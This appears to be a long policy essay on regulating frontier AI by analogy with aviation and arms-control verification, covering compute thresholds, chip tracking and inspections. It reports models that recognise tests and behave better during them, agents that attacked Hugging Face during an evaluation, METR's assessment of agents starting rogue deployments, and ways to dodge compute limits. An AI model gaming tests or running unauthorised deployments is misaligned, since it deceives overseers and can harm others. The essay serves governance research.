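These reforms did not solve Boeing's quality problems. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, and the FAA limited production. By September 2025 the agency was confident enough to let Boeing again issue airworthiness certificates for some of its own MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA also raised the production limit from 38 aircraft a month to 42. At the end of 2025 it still had not certified the two remaining MAX versions, so a familiar design no longer guaranteed quick approval.

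### Amodei's proposal for an AI regulator

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought the form of AI's risks was too unclear for detailed rules, so his company, Anthropic, supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. By June 2026 he had decided that disclosure was not enough and wanted a regulator like the FAA. He pointed to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had built, and expected biological risks to follow.

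The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that trained a very large model cheaply could therefore be exempt. Anthropic accepts that the government may need a threshold based on capability as training becomes more efficient.

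Developers would test their models for four risks:

- helping someone make biological weapons;
- carrying out cyberattacks;
- escaping human control;
- automating research in ways that make the other dangers worse.

Companies would publish the results when releasing a significantly more capable model, and a broader risk report every six months. That report would also cover any internally used models that were substantially riskier than their public ones. Companies would have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of model weights, to the government within 15 days.

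Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator and give it access to its best models and an unredacted copy of its risk report. The evaluator would publish its own view of the risks. To stop companies from hiring the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. This would avoid some of the pressure that Boeing's staff reported, since a developer could not choose or promote its evaluator.

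Anthropic's plan aims to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026), but the options it lists are weaker than a type certificate. An airliner cannot enter service until the FAA approves it. Under Anthropic's main option, a developer could release a model without waiting for approval, and the agency would step in if it found a violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. The agency could then fine the developer, block further releases until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

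Anthropic also suggests possible limits on the agency's power, such as requiring it to go to court for each penalty or barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would leave the agency with less authority than FAA engineers have when they think a manufacturer's analysis is wrong. The agency could do little about a danger its own staff had seen if the developer and its evaluator had both missed it.

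### Whether aviation's methods fit frontier models

A type certificate covers a fixed design, and the manufacturer must reassess any modification. Developers can freeze a model's weights too, but its behaviour also depends on its instructions, the software around it and the tools it can use. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a laboratory's ordering system. A regulator could certify a model together with a particular set of tools and safeguards, and require a new review when these change. That would work for models that run on a developer's own servers, but not for models whose weights are published.

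Listing the ways a model could fail is much harder than it is for an aircraft. Engineers know what a brake or fuel pump is for and can work out what happens without it. No part of a neural network is dedicated solely to refusing to help a poisoner, so engineers cannot draw a comparable diagram of how a part's failure would affect refusals. The FAA's analysis also leaves out sabotage and other intentional acts. Biological weapons and cyberattacks, two of Anthropic's four risks, mostly involve people who deliberately look for a weakness and can try many approaches until one works.

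This difference also makes failure rates estimated from tests less reliable. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If real requests resembled the test requests, the testers could be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than one in 1,000. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it every time. Unlike a fuel pump on a test bench, some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

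Redundancy also gives less protection in AI. A developer can have a second model check the first one's answers, but the same trick may fool both if they learned from similar data. In the example of the two control computers, the system exceeded the limit even if only one failure in 1,000 had a shared cause. Nobody knows what proportion of AI safeguard failures would share a cause, and it could easily be far higher.

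Aviation regulators have ways to regulate what they cannot measure. The FAA exempts evacuation equipment, such as emergency lighting, from its probability rules because too many factors affect an evacuation. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability tests. An AI regulator could likewise require secure storage for weights, monitoring of users and a tested way to shut a model down. It could also adopt part of the strict development process used for aviation software, but not all of it, because nobody can trace the billions of numbers in a frontier model to written requirements the way programmers can trace lines of flight software. Aviation regulators are still working out how to approve machine-learning systems for safety-critical jobs.

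Any of these approaches would need a regulator with its own experts. Aviation has had decades to train them, yet states still satisfied only 63% of ICAO's questions about qualified technical staff at the end of 2024. Anthropic admits that a mature field of independent AI evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized OpenAI's plan for specifying the legal structure in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessor institutions it would depend on. But only a few countries have frontier AI developers, so the world might need half a dozen highly capable AI regulators rather than nearly 200. Their staff would still have to turn down salaries that few governments can match.

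Finally, an airliner has a clear date of entry into service, but an AI model may not, because developers can use it internally before release. Anthropic's plan would require developers to report on their riskiest internal models, but the penalties it lists mainly concern deployment. The FAA lets manufacturers fly uncertified prototypes under experimental certificates, which restrict where they fly and who may be aboard. An AI regulator could issue a similar permit for internal use, limiting which staff could use a new model and which computer systems it could reach until outside testers had examined it.

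### Regulating before the science is mature

Supporters of an AI regulator can reply that aviation did not meet these conditions at first either. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, when engineers understood much less about why aircraft failed. The FAA did not attach numerical probabilities to system failures until 1982. Before that, regulators relied on specific design requirements and on the rule that no single fault should be catastrophic. Even after decades of regulation, two Comet jet airliners broke up in 1954 because their designers had misjudged how repeated pressurisation would weaken the metal.

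This history is a good argument against postponing all regulation until AI risks can be measured. Early inspectors could prevent some accidents without a complete theory of flight, and an AI regulator could similarly reject a developer that had left its model weights unprotected or skipped its tests. Certification also gave manufacturers a reason to keep the records and do the research that later rules required.

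The history gives less reason to trust an early certificate. Each of the Comet crashes killed a few dozen people, and the authorities could ground the remaining aircraft while engineers found the cause. A regulator that approved a dangerous AI model by mistake might not get that chance, especially if the developer had published the weights. Until evaluators can estimate how often safeguards fail, an AI certificate would show that a developer had taken certain precautions and that testers had found no unacceptable danger. It could not support as strong a safety claim as an airliner's type certificate does.

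## What can be monitored from outside: chips, data centres and training runs

A large training run needs chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders can look for, whereas a secret bacterial culture can start from a few grams. Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty therefore begin with chips and data centres.

### Why proposals start with chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification lists what a verifier needs to know: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. The chips' location is the easiest of these to establish from outside.

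Very few companies can make the advanced chips that AI needs. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make them, and that TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated production at the leading edge. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the chip factories. START I, the American-Soviet treaty on nuclear arsenals, is a precedent. According to Wasil and colleagues, its inspectors kept a round-the-clock presence at certain sites and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. A chip is much easier to smuggle than a missile, but a violator would need thousands of chips.

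Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that chips are better to track than electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little space that almost anyone could hide them. The paper proposes a form of accounting in which owners declare their large groups of chips and what the chips did, and verifiers check that the declarations are accurate and complete.

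### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a treaty forbids a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Suppose also that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is about 40% of the rated speed of the H100, a chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022, and it allows for time the chips spend waiting for data. The run then needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

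A developer who wanted to finish the training run in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips. The chips would draw about 45 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and the rest of the server. They would cost about a billion dollars, at roughly $30,000 each.

The number of chips needed depends on their speed and the length of the training run. Chips two and a half times as fast would reduce it from 32,000 to 13,000, and a developer willing to wait a year would need only 8,000 of the slower ones. A rule based only on cluster size can therefore miss the run. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The 32,000 chips in the example have a combined rated speed of about a third of that.

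The research organisation Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. The forbidden run would use less than 5% of its power. If Colossus 2 held only chips like those in the example, it would have about 676,000 of them and could finish the run in a little over four days, provided the work could be split across all of them.

An owner with a site like this has little reason to build a secret one. Building one would mean diverting about 2% of the H100s that analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024, then finding builders, engineers and a power supply without anyone revealing the project. Misuse inside a declared data centre is therefore the more likely breach. A secret site could still go unnoticed, since many ordinary factories also draw 45 megawatts, and it would appeal most to a state whose declared sites were heavily inspected.

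Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into four tasks that cover both kinds of cheating:

- confirm that the chips did the work their owner declared;
- confirm that this work was allowed;
- confirm that the same chips did no other large job;
- confirm that no large group of chips is missing from the declarations.

A verifier has to find data centres and check what they compute, and a cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worse. Excellent records from the Colossus 2 data centre would not help a verifier find a hidden cluster, and a verifier could map every data centre without learning what Colossus 2 had computed.

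### Which methods are ready

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use satellites without a rival's consent, but it needs permission to inspect a building, and some methods depend on rules about the hardware itself. In general, the methods that reveal most about a computation need the most cooperation and are furthest from ready. The table draws mainly on Ansari's ratings, which are one engineer's reading of the published research, and on Baker and colleagues for attached devices and human sources.

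| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, infrared and power data | Where large data centres are and roughly how hard they are working | Usable now, but coarse |
| Site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false records | Usable now, reliability unknown |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Needs engineering work but no new science |
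| Training records that inspectors can rerun | Whether chips did the declared work | Research stage |
| Devices attached to the chips | Whether data traffic or power use fits the declared work | Research stage |
| Counters and locks built into the chip | How many operations a chip has done | Research stage, then years to spread |

A registry gives every advanced chip an ID and tracks it from factory to scrapyard. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows that the chip is nearby, as long as the secret key that identifies it has not leaked. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Accounting for the millions of chips that companies bought before any registry existed is harder.

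**Satellites and power data.** Infrared images can reveal a data centre by its heat, and power company meters show how much electricity it uses. But power data alone cannot show whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined state could put a data centre underground, under water or in a disguised building. Hiding it this way would involve more contractors, who might reveal its existence.

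Inspectors can enter a data centre, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the registry. Governments face no technical obstacle to starting this now. But a rack of chips training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, so inspectors also need some record of what the chips did.

**Training records.** In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed the best-known scheme for such records. As Ansari summarises it, software on the chip periodically saves a copy of the model's weights and computes a short fingerprint of each copy, which changes if anyone alters the weights afterwards. Inspectors later choose some chips at random, and the developer hands over the matching weights, data and code. On a computer both sides trust, inspectors rerun a short stretch of training to see whether one saved copy leads to the next. The developer cannot easily substitute an innocent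 history later, because it would not match the fingerprints, but might have prepared a false one from the start. Shavit left the design of provably secure versions to future research.

**Attached devices.** Verifiers could also put their own equipment beside the chips. Some devices would copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and others would measure power use and temperature. One advantage is that both sides can take the devices apart before installing them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think a focused effort might design, build and install them in as little as several months. That seems optimistic, since Baker and colleagues say that precise monitoring could take one device per chip, or millions in total, and that the most thorough taps would require companies to redesign networking hardware. Harack and colleagues themselves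 say that the difficulty, cost and time of large-scale network monitoring remain open questions.

**Counters on the chip.** A chip that counted its own operations would give the most direct evidence. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find performance problems, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and another four years for enough of them to reach data centres. Secure chips also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module that Intel had put through a demanding certification. If a flaw like that turned up after installation, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

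Ansari argues that such counters do not have to be impossible to break. A state laboratory could alter a few chips under a microscope, but it could hardly alter 32,000 one at a time without leaving traces for inspectors to find. A weakness planted at the factory would be more dangerous because every chip in the batch would have it.

Until the technical methods mature, verifiers would have to rely heavily on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, leaving out staff at Microsoft, which ran the data centres. Hiding a project of that size means keeping hundreds of people quiet, although a state could pick its most loyal staff and watch them closely. As AI does more of the programming, fewer people will need to know about such a project.

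Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Their case rests mostly on attached devices and on security features that some chips already have. Ansari expects the built-in counters to take six to eight years or more. The two estimates are compatible, because a treaty could begin with attached devices and move to counters later. Both depend on governments paying for the work, and few have shown much sign of doing so. In a later article in *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such tools could also check compliance without exposing companies' secrets.

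### How many records inspectors need to check

Nobody could rerun everything a large data centre does, so inspectors would have to sample. If Colossus 2 kept one record per chip per day, it would produce about 247 million records a year. The forbidden run would account for 2.9 million of them, or just over 1%. If 1% of records show forbidden work, the chance that 300 randomly chosen records include none of it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors would find at least one forbidden record about 95% of the time.

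To reach 95% confidence, inspectors need about three divided by the share of records that are forbidden, regardless of how many records there are in total. If the owner had 20 sites like Colossus 2 and could have used any of them, that share would fall to about 0.06% and inspectors would need about 5,000 checks. Stretching the run over three years would not help the owner much, since inspectors would keep sampling throughout. A fast run is more of a problem, because an owner who used the entire site for four days could finish before inspectors drew their sample. Inspectors would then learn of the model only after it existed.

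The 95% figure depends on several conditions:

- **The sample is random.** If the owner can guess which records inspectors will choose, it can keep those clean. Inspectors who save time by checking 30 records in each of ten halls could also miss a run that took place in an eleventh.
- **The records are complete.** Sampling cannot find work on a chip that nobody declared. Inspectors would have to compare the records with the registry and with the chips in the building.
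- **The records are true.** A fingerprint shows that nobody has changed a record since making it. It does not show that the record was honest to begin with, so inspectors have to rerun some of the work.
- **Inspectors recognise forbidden work when they see it.** If they recognise it only half the time, 300 checks succeed about 78% of the time.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet when the rule is a compute threshold. A record from the middle of a run shows that a chip was training something, but not how large the whole run was. Ansari cites a calculation that training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory be disguised as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Criminals do something similar when they split a large payment to stay below a bank's reporting limit. To catch this, inspectors would have to trace which runs started from the results of earlier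 ones, and cloud companies would have to share information about their customers.

Power meters provide a partial check on the records. The forbidden run uses nearly 5% of the site's electricity over 90 days, so inspectors have reason to ask questions if the declared work accounts for only 95% of the total. But they can only estimate how much electricity the declared work should use, and the run would fall within a 5% margin of error. Baker and colleagues expect attached devices in general to have this weakness, and think they suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

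### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the 10^26 run shrinks quickly even if chips do not improve:

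| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 | 0.6 MW |

After three years the developer needs about 1,200 chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building, and the training run no longer reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

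The threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. After three years, the developer would still need about 5,400 chips at the slow end of that range, but about 220 at the fast end. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with alone reducing the compute needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress.

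A developer can get around the threshold even without a general gain in efficiency. It can train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one below the threshold. It can also give a finished model more computing time for each question, which raises performance without further training. Chips improve too, so a limit on the number of chips goes out of date even faster than a limit on operations.

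Distributed training weakens the other assumption behind the table, that the chips sit in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, and nobody knows whether the method will work at that scale. If it does, anyone monitoring training with satellites and power meters will have to look for dozens of small sites instead of one large one.

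Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. To single out the leading developers, the regulator has to raise it about fourfold a year, because the amount of compute in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. One group of researchers has therefore recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. To stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, the regulator has to lower it about threefold a year, and each cut brings in more companies and universities. Because these changes go in opposite directions, one threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

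*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving new models a broad set of capability tests and lowering the compute threshold whenever a model reaches an established score with less compute than before. One of its authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The proposal would base the threshold on evidence rather than a forecast, but each change would come late, because somebody has to train the more efficient model before the regulator can respond.

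Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty can keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely by limiting compute. They see monitoring as a way to watch the leading models closely and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. On that view, a threshold that lasts three years can still be worth having if governments use that time to prepare.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

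Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to stop the erosion instead of living with it. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under the leadership of the United States and China. It contains three numerical limits:

- nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP;
- training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring;
- nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

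Members would have to find the chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory and monitor how all of them are used. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, compulsory declarations, power data and short-notice inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Companies could keep running existing models, and training below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

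The draft's limits are strict enough that they would have forbidden the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The 10^26 FLOP run in the example is a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues argue that this caution is justified because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

Such low limits also mean that the treaty would depend almost entirely on finding and tracking chips. With the chips in the example, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 chips for 90 days and less than half a megawatt, too small a run for satellites to detect. The limit of 16 chips fits the outright ban fairly well, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so anyone with a lawful small cluster could break the approval rule with no inspector nearby. Twenty such clusters linked over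 the internet could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days if distributed training worked as well as training in one place.

To keep the limits from going out of date, the draft also restricts research into more efficient algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that without this restriction, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They think compliance can be checked because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Members would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and make sure that approved training runs used only known methods.

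The restriction on research is the weakest part of the plan. The treaty's other limits last only as long as it holds, yet research leaves much less physical evidence than training does. Mathematicians can work without a data centre, and small experiments could run on 16 chips. If the ban cut the annual efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a given threshold would last nearly three times as long. That would be valuable, but well short of a limit that stays stable for decades.

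Another objection is that the draft leaves the chips in place. If a state expelled the inspectors from a site like Colossus 2, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in days, before other governments had agreed on a response. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories might put a violator a decade or more from success, but they say people would then lose the models they already use. They are betting that good monitoring and a credible threat of enforcement would be enough.

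Critics also worry about the power such a system would give governments, which would track researchers and control access to computing. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence could give far more power to a few company executives. That reply will mostly persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Ansari cites a more general criticism from Mueller, who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over the world's computers. Mueller's criticism applies more strongly to a limit of 16 chips than to one of 30,000.

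Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. They do not claim that governments are ready to sign an agreement.

### What outsiders can see in biology and aviation

Outside inspectors can find a few lasting signs of a large biological weapons programme but hardly any of a small one. In Iraq, inspectors could still learn from suppliers' records how much growth medium the country had bought years earlier, but only a large programme buys it by the tonne.

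An airliner is visible throughout its working life. It carries a registration mark, appears on radar and needs a long runway, and its owner wants air traffic controllers to know where it is. Airliners stay easy to track because they cannot shrink. Engineers have made them much more efficient since the 1960s, but one that carries 200 people is still about the same size.

A frontier training run, like an airliner, can be monitored from outside while it is in operation. For weeks or months it uses large numbers of a known type of chip and draws power steadily. When it ends, the chips are used for other work, and the only evidence of the run, apart from the model itself, is in records, payments and people's memories. Monitoring therefore has to be in place before the run begins.

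The training runs that inspectors need to notice get smaller each year, and chips may become harder to trace as China invests heavily in its own chip industry to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. Ansari estimates that sometime between 2032 and 2036, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough to give governments the leverage to require new monitoring hardware. If serious work on counters built into chips had started in 2026, they would become common between about 2032 and 2034. Registries and inspections could start years earlier, while a forbidden run still needs thousands of chips.

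## What outside monitoring misses: copied models, hidden purposes and trade secrets

With a complete registry of AI chips, and inspectors in every large data centre, governments would know how much computing each developer had done, but not who held copies of the finished models or what people were doing with them.

### Copying

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3. The file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 21 minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice that someone has copied its weights. A treaty that banned possession of a dangerous model would be banning a file, and governments have had little success stopping people from sharing film and music files.

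Pathogens can multiply just as model weights can be copied, but a culture needs food or a freezer, somebody has to carry it, and it can die on the way. Since the 1980s the World Health Organization has authorised only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to hold the smallpox virus. In 2014, however, a scientist clearing out a cold store near Washington found six vials of it that had been there for decades. A forgotten or hidden copy of model weights would be harder to find, because it can be stored encrypted on any drive. Stolen weights are also a finished product, whereas someone who stole all of Boeing's drawings would still need a factory to build an aircraft.

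Running a large model is harder to hide than storing a copy. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips for Kimi K3, while another guide gives a minimum of eight of Nvidia's newest. The draft treaty of November 2025 would let people keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Together, those have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly too little to load all of Kimi K3. A cap on unmonitored chips could therefore limit who runs the largest copied models, though not who has them. It would do little about smaller models. The best one that fits on a single chip scored 40 on Mozilla's chart, 23 points below the top model, and that gap matters only if the dangerous ability is beyond the smaller model.

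### How long a restriction on the leading developers could hold

Most of the leading American companies keep their models' weights private. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had trailed the best closed models in capability by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

Epoch's data also show how a later model can nearly match an earlier one while staying below a compute threshold. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scored 150 on Epoch's index of capabilities. Less than six months later, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model that scored 148, well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25. If both estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth of the compute,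 and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5.

Other measurements of the lag vary with the ability tested. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the leading open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and another, from Amazon, 177 days behind. These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's estimate of four months, the lag is nearly eight months.

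If governments stopped only the leading closed developers, anyone could probably download an equally capable model within four to eight months, and no later agreement could recall it. That delay is long enough to repair many software flaws but not to develop a vaccine, since even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year.

The lag could also change. Some developers are widely believed to have caught up through distillation, training a model on another model's answers, although several Chinese companies deny it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that tighter American rules on renting chips, together with better defences against distillation, might widen the lag to nine months. A ban on publishing weights would hold for longer, but only if China joined it, because nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models are Chinese,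 according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). The lag also applies only to public access, so a spy who copied the weights from a developer's servers would have the model immediately.

### Purpose

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download. @IT reports that Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model without those restrictions. A defender studying an attack asks many of the same questions as an attacker, so safeguards based only on the question will sometimes block defenders. An inspector who counts operations has even less information, since the count is the same for attack and defence.

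Adapting a finished model also leaves little evidence. The small firm in the earlier example fine-tuned a downloaded model with 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At the chip speed used in the last section, 16 chips could finish that training in under six days. The draft treaty would not have required permission for either the chips or the training.

A culture of anthrax is also ambiguous, but it has only a few plausible uses. Its owner is probably developing a vaccine, a drug, a detector or a weapon, and if the owner claims it is for a vaccine, an inspector can ask to see the trials. A general-purpose model could be used for almost anything, so an inspector would not know which records to ask for.

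An airliner is visibly built to carry passengers, but the hijackers of 11 September 2001 used airliners as weapons. Governments responded by screening passengers more strictly and strengthening cockpit doors. A developer can take similar precautions with a model on its own servers by checking who its users are and blocking some requests, but nobody can do this once the weights are public.

### Testing

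Inspectors could avoid the question of purpose by testing what a model can do, but a test shows only what the model did under the testers' conditions, not the most it could do. The group that became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the group's caveat that it would have needed the final version, and the chance to fine-tune it, to judge the model's risky abilities reliably. Even testers with both can miss abilities, because users may later find better tools or techniques for the same weights.

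Models can also behave differently during a test. Anthropic and two outside organisations found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, often recognised tests of its behaviour and then behaved unusually well. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model revealed this awareness about 13% of the time, though it may have recognised more tests. When Anthropic's researchers reduced this awareness, bad behaviour became more common in some cases, but the model still did at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

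If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers can underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in one of every 100 real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Testers would see it misbehave about once in 1,000 tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce random error but would not correct the underestimate.

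Unlike a fuel pump, an AI model may behave better when it is being inspected. The closest engineering precedent is software that Volkswagen's engineers wrote to recognise official emissions tests and fully clean the exhaust only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Evaluators could likewise study how a model behaves in real work, but most records of that work belong to the developer.

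If a treaty banned models with a certain ability, a state might also have a reason to train its model to hide that ability from inspectors. To detect this, the inspectors would need to know how the state had trained the model, which the finished weights may not show.

### Use inside the company

A frontier model has no clear date of entry into service, and it can do harm well before its release. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release.

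In February and March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected this conclusion to become substantially less reassuring within months. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he feared a more capable group of agents, behaving as badly, could hijack computers across the entire internet within six to 12 months.

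Outside monitoring would probably miss the start of such an incident, because agents doing internal research look the same from a satellite as agents serving customers. A prototype airliner, by contrast, has to take off where people can see it. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is a closer comparison, because it killed people without anyone having used the anthrax as a weapon. But that outbreak left patients and graves that investigators could map years later. An AI agent that copied itself to an outside server might leave only computer logs, which the agent or its developer could delete.

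### Inspecting without revealing secrets

Inspectors could narrow all of these gaps if they could examine the models, the training records and the logs of internal use. But an inspector with enough access to judge a frontier developer's compliance may also learn enough to copy its methods. The American drug industry had a similar fear about the BWC protocol in 2001, because a swab from a fermenter can contain a company's production strain. Aviation mostly avoids this problem because manufacturers show their designs to their own governments first, and ICAO's auditors do not need to see them.

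Managed access means arranging an inspection so that inspectors can check compliance without seeing unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows it during challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another at short notice. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a sample of rooms instead of entering all of them. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way. Parties have rehearsed these inspections, but none demanded a real one in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access works against a state trying to hide a violation.

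An AI inspection could use a sealed computer for the reruns that Shavit proposed, so that the inspector would see only whether the result matched the developer's records. This could work for a cap on compute, because the inspector needs to know how much training took place, not why it worked. It is much less suitable for a rule about dangerous capabilities or safety. Judging those may require access to the training data, the methods and the model itself for long experiments, which is also the access a competitor would most want.

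Cryptography might remove the need to trust a sealed computer. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a fingerprint of its data and weights, which commits the developer to them without revealing them. It then runs the computation and produces a mathematical proof that the result follows from the committed data. Anyone can check the proof quickly without learning anything else about the data or weights.

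Producing the proof takes far more computing than the training itself, and this is the main obstacle. Kaizen, a research system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Frontier models have many thousands of times as many parameters and train for a great many steps. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the most needed and least mature tools for treaty verification.

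Faster proofs would still leave two gaps. A proof about one computation does not rule out others, so inspectors would still have to account for every chip. A proof also covers only claims that can be stated precisely in mathematics. "This run used fewer than 10^25 operations" is such a claim, but nobody knows how to state "this model will not help a poisoner" mathematically.

### Embedded evaluators

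For now, the most practical way to see what happens inside a frontier developer is to use embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host a team of these evaluators. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training that produced them.

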